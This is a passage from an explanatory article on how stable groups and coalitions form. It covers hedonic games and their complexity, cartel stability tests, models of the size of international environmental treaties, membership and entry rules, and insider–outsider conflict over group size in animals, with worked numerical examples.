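The size of the population also affects which groups form. If the six-person example has two people of each ability instead of one, the two 10s and two 9s form a group of four and earn 12.8 each. The 8s lose their place in the top group and pair up with each other for 9.6 each. In this case, a larger population lets people be choosier, and every group becomes more homogeneous. Farrell and Scotchmer showed that enlarging the population in this way can also make groups less homogeneous, depending on an elasticity condition.

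According to Castañeda Álvarez, Marek Pycia showed in 2012 that a sharing rule guarantees a stable partition for all possible levels of output only if any two people always agree on how to rank the groups that contain them both. Equal shares and pay in proportion to ability both meet this condition, but a compromise between them can fail to. Suppose the trio of the 10, the 9 and the 8 shares a quarter of its output equally and the rest in proportion to ability. The 10 and the 9 would then gain slightly by admitting the 4, while the 8 would lose slightly. These six people may still have a stable partition, but such a compromise does not guarantee one.

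### How hard stable groups are to find

With equal sharing, a computer can find the stable partition of twenty people by calculating at most 210 shares. Examining every partition would take far longer, since there are about 52 trillion.

There is no such shortcut for groups based on personal likes and dislikes. Computer scientists usually study them as additively separable games, which Bogomolnaia and Jackson introduced. Each player gives every other player a positive, negative or zero score, and values a group at the sum of the scores they gave its other members. Being alone is worth zero.

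Checking whether a given partition is Nash-stable is easy even in these games. With twenty players, each has at most twenty alternatives to consider. But checking for core stability may involve more than a million possible coalitions, any of which might block the partition. Every known method needs a very long search in some cases.

Checking whether a partition is core stable is coNP-complete. A blocking coalition is quick to confirm once found, but no known fast method always finds one or rules one out. Chen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals*, proved that checking is coNP-complete even when players only divide others into friends and enemies and care most about having friends. Bullinger and colleagues note that a core-stable partition always exists for these preferences, but it can still be hard to tell whether a particular partition is core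 stable. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) completed the proof that checking is also coNP-complete in all the standard versions of games where players care about their friends' happiness as well as their own.

Deciding whether any stable partition exists is harder than checking a given one. For Nash stability, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed partition is quick to check, but no known method finds a stable one quickly in every case. For core stability, even checking a proposed partition is hard, and Gerhard Woeginger proved that deciding whether a stable one exists belongs to a more difficult class called Σ₂ᵖ-complete. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) showed that the problem remains just as hard when all scores are mutual and most of them are zero.

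Mutual scores guarantee that a Nash-stable partition exists. If you and I value each other equally, and so does every other pair, then when I gain by changing groups, the other players gain the same amount in total. My new companions gain what I now enjoy from them, and my old companions lose what I gave up. Every move that benefits the mover therefore raises the total happiness of all players. The number of partitions is finite, so the moves must eventually stop, and the partition at which they stop is Nash-stable. Some players may still be able to do better by forming a new group together, since a core-stable partition need not exist even when scores are mutual.

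These results concern the worst cases, and ordinary cases can be much easier. In games with random preferences, computers can efficiently find individually stable partitions, according to work that Bullinger and colleagues cite, but a Nash-stable partition almost never exists. This suggests that a division into groups is much more likely to last if groups can veto newcomers than if anyone can join.

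Real groups may stay together partly because a blocking coalition is hard to find. Twenty people could remain in a division that is not core-stable because none of them has found the combination of people who would all be better off together.

### Limits on group size

An organiser can also cap the size of groups, as teachers do with project teams. Castañeda Álvarez found that when players are paid in proportion to ability, the stable partitions are those in which players form as many full groups as they can and any left over form one smaller group. Computer scientists call her voting test of stability "popularity".

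With a cap of four, the six people would form a group of four and a pair. Under this rule, members care only about the size of their group, so any such split is stable, whoever ends up in the pair. Total output is 47.85 if the 3 and the 2 form the pair, but only 45.75 if the 10 and the 9 do. Castañeda Álvarez describes all these partitions as efficient within the cap, which is true in the sense that nobody could earn more without someone else earning less, but they do not all maximize total output.

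A cap has a different effect under equal sharing. With a cap of two, the 10 and the 9 pair up and leave out the 8. The 8 stays alone, because it would earn 8 that way and only 7.2 with the 4. The 4 and the 3 form the other pair, and total output falls from 45.5 to 41.2.

Bullinger and colleagues also considered minimum sizes. British hiking expeditions for the Duke of Edinburgh's Award, for example, require groups of four to seven. A minimum can make it impossible to place everyone. If groups must have five to seven members, eight people can form only one group, which leaves at least one person out. In general, *n* people can form groups of λ to μ members only if *n* ≤ μ⌊*n*/λ⌋, where ⌊*n*/λ⌋ is the largest number of groups of λ that *n* people can fill.

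When groups have a minimum size, stability depends on whether people may leave a group that would then be too small. Suppose a teacher tells four students to form groups of two or three. One popular student likes the other three and is liked by them, but those three are indifferent to each other. The students must split into two pairs, so one of the three is with the popular student and the other two are together. Either of those two would rather join the popular student, and nobody would object, but the move would leave one student alone, which breaks the rule. If students may leave anyway, no valid division is stable, even when both groups can veto the move. If the teacher forbids such departures, every division into pairs is stable.

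Bullinger and colleagues proved that when scores are mutual and people may not leave a group below its minimum size, a Nash-stable division exists whenever any valid division does. When scores are not mutual, a stable division is guaranteed to exist only if both the group a person leaves and the group they join can veto the move.

A cap on group size does not usually make stable groups easier to find. Bullinger and colleagues gave a fast method for finding contractually individually stable divisions under any cap. They also gave one for finding contractually Nash-stable divisions, where they exist, when groups can have at most two members. For the other combinations of test and cap, they proved that deciding whether a stable division exists is NP-complete. They cite a 2024 study by Levinger and colleagues, which found that core stability remains hard under a cap. But if people may regroup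 only when no one left behind is worse off, a stable division always exists and is quick to find.

If every group must have an exact size, nobody can move until someone else makes room. Bilò and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether a division would last by checking whether people would want to swap places.

Size limits can also trap people in groups they dislike. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (2026) is about the requirement that everyone be at least as well off in their group as alone. Without a minimum size, any Nash-stable division meets this requirement, because an unhappy member can always leave to be alone. With a minimum of two, a Nash-stable division may include a pair who strongly dislike each other, because neither can leave to be alone and every other group is full.

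## Testing stability when outsiders also benefit

When a group's work also benefits outsiders, members are usually glad to admit anyone, but it is hard to find people who would rather pay their share than let others pay. A household that refuses to pay for the street's snowplough, for example, still gets a clear road. Lawyers, by contrast, compete to join a partnership because those the partners reject get none of the profits.

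### Cartels and the firms outside them

The conditions of internal and external stability come from research on cartels. D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, considered an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and restrict output to raise the price. The other firms take that price as given and produce as much as is profitable. All the firms sell at the same price, but the outsiders sell more and therefore earn more. George Stigler had observed in 1950 that other firms encourage the promoter of a merger in almost every way except by joining it.

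This seems to doom any cartel, but a firm that leaves also lowers the price it will get, because total output rises. Let *in*(*M*) be the profit of each member of a cartel of *M* firms, and *out*(*M*) the profit of each firm outside it. The cartel is internally stable if

*in*(*M*) ≥ *out*(*M* − 1),

because a firm that leaves becomes an outsider to a cartel with one member fewer. It is externally stable if

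*out*(*M*) ≥ *in*(*M* + 1),

because a firm that joins becomes a member of a cartel with one member more.

d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some cartel always passes both tests. Start with one firm and let others join one at a time for as long as joining pays. Each larger cartel is internally stable, because its newest member gained by joining and the firms are all alike. The process ends when nobody else wants to join or nobody is left outside.

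In one of their examples, each firm's costs rise with the square of its output, and the stable cartel has three members in any industry of four or more firms. Suppose there are ten firms, each earning $125,000 without a cartel.

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $126,300 | $127,500 |
| 3 | $127,900 | $130,800 |
| 4 | $130,200 | $135,600 |

A member of the cartel of three would lose $400 by leaving, and a fourth firm would lose $600 by joining. If all ten firms joined, each would earn $166,700, but a firm that then left would earn $196,500.

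The test depends on each firm being large enough to affect the price. In an industry of many tiny firms, one departure would not change the price, so every member would gain by leaving and no cartel would be stable.

### The smallest group that gains

In the public goods game with 16 people, 10 units each and a marginal return of 0.2, coalition members left until nobody remained when they had to contribute everything whatever the coalition's size. The same test gives a different result if members contribute only when doing so makes them better off as a group, which takes at least six members.

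With six members, each receives 0.2 × 60 = 12 units. If one left, the other five could only break even, so they would stop contributing and the leaver would have 10. All six therefore stay. With seven members, each receives 14. But a member who left would keep 10 units and collect another 12 from the six who carried on, for a total of 22. The seventh leaves, and for the same reason no outsider joins the six. (Coalitions of up to four also pass both tests, but only because they contribute nothing and one more member would not change that.)

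The number would be five if people who only break even contributed anyway. Karp and Simon (2012) assume this in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, in a treaty version of this example that they take from the economist Scott Barrett. That assumption changes the number only when the marginal return divides evenly into 1. At 0.19, five members would lose by contributing, so the number is six either way.

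A lower marginal return makes the stable coalition larger, because it takes more people to make contributing worthwhile.

| Marginal return | Stable number of contributors | Total gain they produce | Total gain if all 16 contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 210 | 1,120 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 132 | 352 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 66 | 96 |

Participation is therefore highest when the gains from cooperating are smallest. Anything that makes contributions more valuable, such as a cheaper way to cut pollution, shrinks the coalition. Karp and Simon mention three sets of laboratory experiments that moderately supported the prediction of low participation in simple games of this kind.

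### Why the simplest treaties stop at three

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, applied the cartel test to pollution treaties. They required a treaty to be profitable for its members as well as stable, and found that only a fraction of the negotiating countries tend to sign. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from two models that treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

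The most quoted result in this literature is that at most three countries will cooperate. Harstad derives it from a model in which each unit of emissions does harm *c* to every country. A country acting alone cuts its emissions until cutting one more unit would cost it *c*. Cutting a further *x* units costs it *bx*²/2 after deducting the benefit to itself, where *b* measures how steeply the cost rises.

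Members of a coalition of *M* countries also count the harm they do to each other. Each extra unit that a member cuts saves the others (*M* − 1)*c* and costs the member *bx*. The members therefore cut until the two are equal, at

*x* = (*M* − 1)*c*/*b*.

A member's own cut costs it *bx*²/2, and it gains *cx* from each of the other *M* − 1 members. In units of *c*²/*b*, the cost is (*M* − 1)²/2 and the benefit is (*M* − 1)², so staying is worth

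(*M* − 1)²/2.

If it leaves, it makes no extra cut. The other *M* − 1 members continue, but each now cuts only (*M* − 2)*c*/*b*, because they no longer count the harm to the leaver. Leaving is therefore worth

(*M* − 1)(*M* − 2).

Staying is at least as good when (*M* − 1)/2 ≥ *M* − 2, which means that *M* is at most 3.

| Members | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
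| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |

With three members, each is indifferent between staying and leaving. A pair is also stable, since a third country would gain nothing by joining.

Whether a coalition is stable does not depend on the harm *c* or the cost *b*. If the harm doubles, members cut twice as much and every value in the table quadruples, so the comparison between staying and leaving is unchanged. Larger coalitions fail because members' costs grow faster than their influence. A country that leaves a coalition of ten gains 40.5 from cutting less itself and loses only 9 because the other nine also cut less.

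Three cooperating countries achieve very little when many others share the problem. By Karp and Simon's formula, they get about 12% of the possible gain if there are ten countries in all, and 0.12% if there are a hundred.

The members could pay others to join. When a fourth country joins three, its payoff falls from 6 to 4.5, while each of the three goes from 2 to 4.5. If each of the three paid it 0.5, they would cover its loss and still have 4 each. But any of the four could then leave and get 6. Keeping them all would take 24, and the coalition has only 18. This is why payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, only if some countries commit themselves to the scheme, as Carraro and Siniscalco found.

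### How large real treaties are

Real environmental treaties have 25 members on average, and more than three-quarters have more than five, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. The Kyoto Protocol required cuts from 37 countries. According to the United Nations' *The Paris Agreement*, 195 parties have joined that agreement. The economists Charles Kolstad and Michael Toman called the contrast between real treaties and theory the "Paradox of International Agreements".

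Counting members is a weak test of the theory, however, because the model is about countries that make costly emissions cuts for each other's benefit. A treaty can have many members if it requires little more than they would have done anyway. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own plan for reducing emissions. Even so, the United States, one of the largest emitters, left on January 27, 2026, and is due to leave the underlying United Nations climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

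A more informative test is whether demanding treaties attract fewer members. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, in *The Participation Dilemma*, reviewed the research on which countries ratify environmental treaties. The largest study to compare treaties by their content covered 200 of them and found that tighter obligations reduce participation, as the theory implies, but stricter monitoring and enforcement do not. The latter result fits the simple model, in which members always keep their promises and monitoring is no burden to them. Monitoring may even attract real governments if it makes other countries' promises more believable.

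Bellelli and colleagues also report that regional treaties are much more likely to win ratification than global ones. The three-member model is consistent with this if several coalitions can exist at once. Suppose nine countries form three trios. Each country gets 2 from its own trio and 6 from each of the others, for a total of 14. A country that left its trio would still get 14, and one that joined another trio would get 12.5, so no country gains by leaving or switching. The three trios obtain 44% of the gain from all nine countries cooperating, compared with 15% for a single trio, so the model's prediction of three members per treaty is less gloomy when several treaties can form.

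### Costs that do not keep rising as fast

Asking less of members can enlarge a coalition, as can delaying obligations until enough countries have joined. The limit of three members also depends on the assumed costs. Karp and Simon proved that this limit holds if each extra unit of cuts brings the same benefit and the cost of one more unit rises steadily or ever faster. If that cost rises ever faster, the limit falls to two. If it rises more slowly beyond some point, a stable coalition can be any size.

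Their explanation splits the effect of joining into two steps. A fourth country first raises its own cuts to the level that the three members already make, for a net loss of 2. Then all four cut further because they now count the harm to one more country, which gains the newcomer 0.5. The newcomer would break even if marginal cost rose only a quarter as fast beyond the three members' level, because the four would then cut much more and the second step would be worth 2.

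Larger coalitions need a much flatter cost curve. For all *N* countries to cooperate, marginal cost beyond the level that *N* − 1 members choose must rise at no more than 1/(*N* − 2)² of its earlier rate. That fraction is 1/64 with ten countries and 1/9,604 with a hundred. The proof shows that large coalitions are possible, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for a cost curve to flatten that much at exactly the right point.

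A choice between technologies can produce the same effect more naturally. Karp and Simon describe countries that burn coal and could switch to gas or solar power. Suppose each country emits one unit, and every unit that anyone cuts is worth 1 to each country. Gas halves a country's emissions at a cost of 0.6, and solar power eliminates them at a cost of 5.45. No country would switch alone. A group of two to nine would choose gas, and a group of ten or more would choose solar power. In a group of ten, each member gets 10 − 5.45 = 4.55. If one left, the other nine would use gas instead and the leaver would get 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, so all ten stay.

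This coalition's stability is sensitive to the cost of solar power. If solar power cost 5.55, a member would get 4.45 and leave, and only a pair of countries using gas would be stable. At a cost of 5.65, it would take eleven countries to justify solar power, and a coalition of those eleven would be stable. Karp and Simon acknowledge that the stability of large treaties may depend sensitively on such details.

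### Countries that differ

These models treat countries as identical, but making some more vulnerable to pollution than others does not necessarily produce a larger stable coalition. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, examined two types of country that differ in how much pollution harms them. They found that a stable coalition could include at most two countries of each type. When the difference was large, a stable coalition could include only one type, and in some cases introducing a difference broke up an otherwise stable coalition.

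Two countries in Harstad's model illustrate why. Suppose *b* is 1, and a unit of emissions does harm of 1 to one country and 1.5 to the other. If they cooperate, each makes extra cuts in proportion to the other's harm. The less affected country makes the larger cut, at a cost of 1.125, and gains only 1 in return. Its partner gains 2.25 at a cost of 0.5. The less affected country would therefore refuse to cooperate, although two identical countries would cooperate.

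If the badly affected country paid its partner 1, both would gain. Several studies that Diamantoudi and colleagues review find that differences between countries can help when countries can make such payments. One study found large stable coalitions even without payments when the differences were large enough, but these coalitions achieved very little.

### Agreements of negotiable length

The simple model also treats the decision to join as final, but real treaties expire and governments negotiate new ones. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) showed that large coalitions can be stable when members choose how long their agreement lasts and the agreement limits their emissions but not their investments in green technology.

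Such agreements create a hold-up problem. A country that has built many wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for larger cuts at the next negotiation. If that negotiation is soon, the country has less reason to build wind farms. Short agreements therefore discourage investment, and a full coalition prefers long ones.

Suppose one country stays out when the others expected it to join. They expect it to join at the next round, so they sign a short agreement instead of locking in a smaller coalition. Everyone invests less in the meantime, and the resulting extra emissions also harm the absent country. This harm makes more countries willing to join.

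How many depends on whether technology is a cheap way of cutting emissions. Let χ be the rate at which the marginal cost of green technology rises, divided by the rate at which the marginal cost of using less energy rises. If countries value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, and χ is greater than δ, a country is willing to stay in a coalition of up to

3 + 2δ/(χ − δ)

members. With δ at 0.9, the limit is 21 when χ is 1, but four when χ is 2 and three when χ is 5. The others must also be willing to wait for the absent country. When χ is 1, they are willing if the full coalition would have no more than 40 members, so the limit remains 21.

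A treaty that also covered members' investments could backfire, because a short agreement would then do no harm and the limit would return to three members. Harstad concludes that countries should set a treaty's length after they know who has joined, because fixing it in advance removes the threat of a short agreement. The argument depends on the hold-up problem. Harstad's survey cites a 2023 study in which Eichner and Kollenbach changed the order of decisions so that short agreements no longer discouraged investment, and found that coalitions were small again.

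Domestic politics can give governments another reason to sign a treaty. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, studied politicians who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while in office. They found that more countries sign under these conditions, especially where politics is unstable and polarised.

### Looking more than one move ahead

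In the cartel test, a country deciding whether to leave assumes that all the others will stay. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted the pessimistic theories based on this assumption with an optimistic one in which all countries can cooperate. Parkash Chander and Tulkens reached the optimistic conclusion by assuming that if some countries leave, the rest split up and each acts alone. A country that left would then lose everything it gained from the treaty, so a coalition of any size would be stable. But the threat to split up is hard to believe, because the remaining countries would usually do better by staying together.

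A farsighted country instead works out what the others would want to do. A coalition has farsighted stability if no member gains by leaving, after accounting for the further moves their exit would cause. Suppose countries can only leave, and those that leave stay single. In the three-member model, each member of a coalition of *M* gets (*M* − 1)²/2 and each single country outside it gets *M*(*M* − 1).

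- Four members get 4.5 each. One can leave and get 6, because the other three will stay together. Four is unstable.
- Five members get 8 each. One that left would like to get 12 from the other four, but four is unstable. Another country would leave, and the first would end up with 6. Five is stable.
- Six members get 12.5 each. One can leave and get 20, because five is stable. Six is unstable.

An unstable size just below a coalition therefore protects it. If *k* is the largest stable size below *M*, a coalition of *M* is stable when

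(*M* − 1)²/2 ≥ *k*(*k* − 1).

Starting from three, the stable sizes are 3, 5, 8, 12, 18 and so on.

### When leavers can form their own groups

In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) used the same costs and benefits but obtained the sequence 3, 5, 8, 13, 20. In their model, countries propose coalitions one after another, and those outside one coalition can form another. A coalition of everyone is stable if no country or group of countries would do better by going first and letting the rest regroup.

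The table compares the two assumptions, with bold type where leaving pays.

| Members | Value of staying | Value of leaving if leavers stay single | Value of leaving if leavers can regroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | **6** | **6** |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 24.5 | 20 | 22 |
| 12 | 60.5 | 56 | **62** |
| 13 | 72 | **132** | 64 |
| 18 | 144.5 | 132 | **164** |
| 20 | 180.5 | **306** | 176.5 |

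The sequences diverge at a coalition of twelve. If one country leaves, three more follow, and eight remain. If those three stay single, the first leaver gets 56 from the eight's cuts, less than the 60.5 it got as a member. But the three would gain by forming a trio, whose cuts are worth another 6 to the first leaver. That raises its total to 62, so it leaves.

A coalition of thirteen is then stable because a coalition of twelve is not. The best alternative is for five countries to leave together. Each of them would get 8 from their own coalition and 56 from the remaining eight, a total of 64, which is less than the 72 they get by staying. If countries that left had to stay single, a coalition of twelve would be stable, so a member of the thirteen could leave and get 132.

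Harstad's survey explains farsightedness using an example in which countries can only leave, but the stable sizes it gives are Ray and Vohra's. Under the rule the survey describes, the stable sizes after eight would be 12 and 18.

Farsighted countries achieve much more cooperation, which matters more than the exact sizes of their coalitions. Ray and Vohra proved that when a coalition of all the countries is unstable, they still form one coalition with more than half of the countries and one or more smaller ones. Ten countries would split into coalitions of eight and two and obtain 80% of the possible gain, compared with 12% from a single coalition of three. A hundred countries would form at most seven coalitions.

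These results require countries to predict a long chain of moves and to keep to their first decision. With four countries, for example, one stays out and gets 6, while the other three cooperate and get 2 each. If all four cooperated, they would get a total of 18 instead of 12, so the three could afford to pay the fourth to join them. Ray and Vohra rule this out by assuming that a coalition cannot change once it has formed. They also point out that the payment would not help if countries foresaw it, because each would then want to be the one that stayed out and got paid.

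Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, did allow countries to renegotiate. In their model of economic growth and climate change, farsighted countries differ in wealth, productivity and fossil fuel reserves. Several large coalitions could coexist. When governments were very patient and all energy came from exhaustible fossil fuels, the stable sizes followed a different sequence, in which each number is the sum of the three before it (for example, 7, 13, 24 and 44). The prediction that farsighted countries form larger coalitions therefore also holds in this model, but the particular sizes differ.

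## Choosing who decides on entry and exit

Treaty models usually let any country join and any member leave. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that almost every real environmental treaty is also open to any country that applies. NATO, the European Union and the World Trade Organization, by contrast, vote on new members. The same payoffs can produce groups of very different sizes, depending on whose consent is needed to join or leave.

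### One payoff curve, several sizes

Suppose each member of a group of *n* people receives 12*n* − *n*². Extra members raise this payoff until the group reaches six, after which crowding lowers it.

| Members | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each receives | 11 | 20 | 27 | 32 | 35 | 36 | 35 | 32 | 27 | 20 | 11 |

If there is only one group and outsiders arrive one at a time, free entry produces a group of ten. The tenth member gets 20 instead of the 11 they would get alone, but an eleventh would gain nothing by joining, because each member would then get only 11. If the members control entry, they stop at six, because a seventh would cut each member's payoff from 36 to 35. The total gain over living alone is highest, at 168, with seven or eight members, compared with 150 with six and 90 with ten. As in the law office, the best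 size by this measure is between the size the members choose and the size free entry produces.

The overcrowding can disappear when outsiders can form their own groups. Suppose twelve people can move freely, and ten are in the group while two are alone. The two pair up and get 20 each. A member of the ten can now get 27 by joining them, the next can get 32, and people keep moving until there are two groups of six, where everyone gets the highest payoff on the curve. This is Nash-stable, because anyone who switched groups would get 35 and anyone who left to be alone would get 11.

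With ten people, free movement does the opposite. Suppose they start in two groups of five and get 35 each. One of them can get 36 by switching, which leaves a group of six and a group of four. Each of the four then gains by following, because the larger group, even as it gets more crowded, still gives each member more than the shrinking one. All ten end up together with 20 each, and nobody leaves, because a person alone gets 11.

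Requiring consent stops this slide at different points.

| Who must agree to a move | Where two groups of five end up | Total received |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person moving | One group of 10 | 200 |
| The mover and the group joined | Groups of 6 and 4 | 344 |
| The mover and the group left | Two groups of 5 | 350 |

The five members of the receiving group accept the first mover, who raises their payoff to 36, but refuse the next. The group left behind would refuse even the first departure, because losing a member would cut the payoff of the other four from 35 to 32.

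A veto over departures does best here only because the ten people started in the right groups. If twelve people start in three groups of four, each person gets 32, and nobody can move because every departure would hurt the three people left behind. If people could leave freely but needed consent to join, they would rearrange themselves into two groups of six and get 36 each.

### Insiders and outsiders among animals

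Sibly argued in 1983 that animal groups outgrow their best size, and by the same reasoning this group grows from six to ten. Biologists soon replied that whether this happens depends on the payoffs and on who controls entry. Brown and Brown (1999), in *The Evolution of coloniality*, describe a 1985 reply by Luc-Alain Giraldeau and Darren Gillis, who pointed out that the best size can be stable if payoffs fall steeply beyond it. For example, if a seventh animal reduced everyone's payoff to 10, a solitary animal would do better not to join, and the group would stay at six without having to keep anyone out.

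When payoffs fall gradually as a group grows, an outsider may gain by joining even though the members lose. Masahiko Higashi and Norio Yamamura analysed this insider–outsider conflict in 1993. In the example, a seventh animal would gain 24 by joining, and the six members would lose a total of 6. An eighth would gain 21, and the seven members would lose a total of 21. A ninth would gain 16, and the eight members would lose a total of 40. If the side with more at stake wins, the seventh is admitted, the ninth is kept out, and the eighth could be either.

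Kinship brings the two sides closer together. Giraldeau and Caraco (1993), in *Genetic relatedness and group size in an aggregation economy*, used Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection can favour an act if

*r* × (effect on relatives) + (effect on self) > 0,

where *r* measures relatedness and is 0.5 for full siblings. They applied it first to a solitary animal that is deciding whether to join, and then to a group that decides as a unit whether to repel a newcomer.

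Under their rule, if all the animals in the example are full siblings, an outsider would still join as the eighth member, because its gain of 21 exceeds half of the others' loss, which is 10.5. It would not join as the ninth, because it would gain only 16 and half of the others' loss is 20. Members would admit a seventh sibling, since half of its gain is 12 and they lose only 6, but they would refuse an eighth. Compared with unrelated animals, relatives therefore form smaller groups under free entry (eight instead of ten) and larger groups under member control (seven instead of six).

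*Group size and the resolution of insider–outsider conflict in animal societies* (2023) also predicts larger groups when outsiders are more closely related to members, provided that admission harms members a lot or benefits the outsider little. Under those conditions, members have a stronger reason to fight than the outsider does.

Keeping others out takes effort, however. In Schniter's *Conflict-Mediated Group Size Regulation* (2026), members compare what each would lose by accepting a newcomer with what each would lose by joining forces to exclude it. The loss from exclusion rises with the size of the group. Groups stay at their best size when exclusion is the smaller loss, and otherwise repeatedly outgrow that size and split. If each animal in the example lost 2 by repelling an intruder, a group of six would let in a seventh, because each would lose only 1 by accepting it. The group would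 then repel an eighth, because each member would lose 3 by letting it in.

Some animals may have no best group size to defend. Brown and Brown reviewed 47 studies of breeding success in bird colonies, and only seven gave even weak evidence that an intermediate size was best. Great blue herons form larger colonies where there is more feeding habitat nearby, so a bird may do equally well in a large colony at a rich site and a small colony at a poor one.

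Gerard, Bideau and colleagues (2002), in *Herd Size in Large Herbivores*, argue that models like Sibly's do not fit grazing herds even if members repel newcomers. Small herds are the most common, and the number of herds falls steadily as size increases. A model in which herds merge whenever they meet and animals sometimes wander off reproduces this pattern without anyone preferring a particular size. The average herd size is about

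√(*ad*/2*p*),

where *d* is the number of animals per unit of area, *a* is the area within which they notice one another, and *p* is the share that wander off at each step. Four times the density, or four times the visible area, doubles the average herd. The authors' point is that larger herds on open grassland need not be an adaptation to predators. An entry rule can only explain group size where animals, or people, actually decide whom to accept.

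### Addresses, lists and votes

Economists make entry rules precise by treating membership as a game in which all the players announce their choices at the same time. Eyckmans and Finus (2003), in *Coalition Formation in a Global Warming Game*, compare three such games:

- **Open membership.** Each player announces a number, like an address, and everyone who announces the same number forms a coalition. A player can join any coalition by announcing its number.
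- **Restricted open membership.** Players can also announce zero, which means staying alone. This lets a single player refuse company, but a coalition of two or more still has to accept anyone.
- **Exclusive membership.** Each player announces a list of the people they want in their coalition, and only players with identical lists end up together. Nobody can join unless all the members have listed them.

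A partition is stable if some set of announcements produces it and no player would gain by changing their own announcement. Each step down this list only removes possible moves, as vetoes do in hedonic games, so a partition that is stable under one rule is also stable under the next.

With exclusive lists, a player who changes their announcement can only end up alone. Two groups of five are therefore stable in the example, because each member gets 35 and would get only 11 alone. Five pairs are also stable, even though each person gets only 20. Two pairs would gain by merging, but all four people would have to change their lists at once, so stability under this rule is weak evidence that people are in good groups.

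Voting is closer to how real clubs admit members. In *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory* (Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix, 2008), members vote on anyone who wants to join, and each votes in favour if their own payoff would rise. Admission requires either a majority or a unanimous vote. The five pairs are unstable under both rules, because both members of a pair would vote to admit a third person and someone would want to join. As before, any grouping that is stable under open membership is also stable under majority voting, and any that is stable under majority voting is also stable under unanimity.

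In *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, Finus and Rundshagen (2009) compared six membership rules for cases in which a coalition benefits outsiders. They found that agreements are easier to sustain under exclusive than under open membership, and easier still when forming a coalition requires more consensus. This result holds however much the countries involved differ. An earlier paper, *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (2003), lists the six rules as open membership, restricted open membership and four kinds of exclusive membership that require different degrees of unanimity.

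This happens because the rules affect what a member can do after leaving. When every group is open, a member stays only if their own group is at least as good as any other they could join. When other groups can refuse, the alternative may be to live alone, which is usually worse. In the groups of six and four, the four stay where they are only because the six will not admit them. Some rules that need unanimity also dissolve a coalition when one member withdraws, so that the leaver cannot benefit from what the others would have kept providing. It may be hard to believe that the coalition would really dissolve, as with the threat to break up a treaty.

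### Groups that harm outsiders

A stable agreement may harm everyone outside it. In *Stable coalition structures with externalities* (1997), the economist Sang-Seung Yi showed that the effect of an entry rule depends on whether coalitions help or harm outsiders.

In *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, Yi studied ventures that harm outsiders, such as banks linking their cash machines or firms pooling their research. The members cut their own costs and take business from their rivals. Outsiders always want to join a large venture, and under open membership the only stable outcome is a single venture of the whole industry, which is also best for society. If members can refuse entry, they often do, because a newcomer brings one firm's assets but gains access to everyone's, so its costs fall much more than the existing members' costs do.

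One of Yi's examples leads back to the payoff curve. Suppose there are ten firms, and a firm's unit cost falls by 1 for each member of its venture. If *k* firms form a venture and the others stay alone, then with suitable demand each member sells

(90 + 12*k* − *k*²)/11

units and earns the square of that number. The members would again like to be six. But a firm outside the venture now loses as the venture grows, whereas a person outside the group always got 11.

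| Firms in the venture | Profit of a member | Profit of a firm outside |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84 |
| 6 | 131 | 42 |
| 9 | 113 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | – |

With open membership, all ten firms join the venture. When nine are in, the tenth would gain 93 by joining, so it might offer to pay for admission. But the nine members would lose a total of 118, so no fee worth paying would cover their loss. They would lose because the industry would produce more and the price would fall, which benefits customers. Yi therefore concludes that payments between firms do not remove the reason to exclude rivals, and that a legal right to join can be in the public interest.

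Members who control entry must also consider what the rejected firms will do. Yi uses a unanimity game from Bloch's *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, in which firms propose ventures in turn and a venture forms only if all its members agree. In this game, a venture of six would face a rival venture of four, and its members would earn 107 each. The first venture does better to take eight firms and leave two, because its members then earn 119 each. The other two firms form a pair and earn 24 each.

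One such dispute went to court when Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, alleged that Visa had caused it substantial harm by refusing it membership. Visa argued that it needed its rules to protect past investments in its network, and that admitting Dean Witter would reduce competition between the two networks. Yi's model leaves out investment, so it cannot be used to assess Visa's first argument. Its result favoring open entry also assumes that firms are alike. Belleflamme (1998) found in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* that open membership no longer guarantees a single industry-wide venture when firms differ.

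### Groups that help outsiders

The ranking of the rules can reverse when outsiders benefit from a coalition. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998) considers firms whose discoveries leak to their competitors. In this case, exclusive membership leads to more concentrated coalitions and more research than open membership. A coalition of all firms would be best, but it rarely forms under either rule because firms would rather benefit from research that others pay for.

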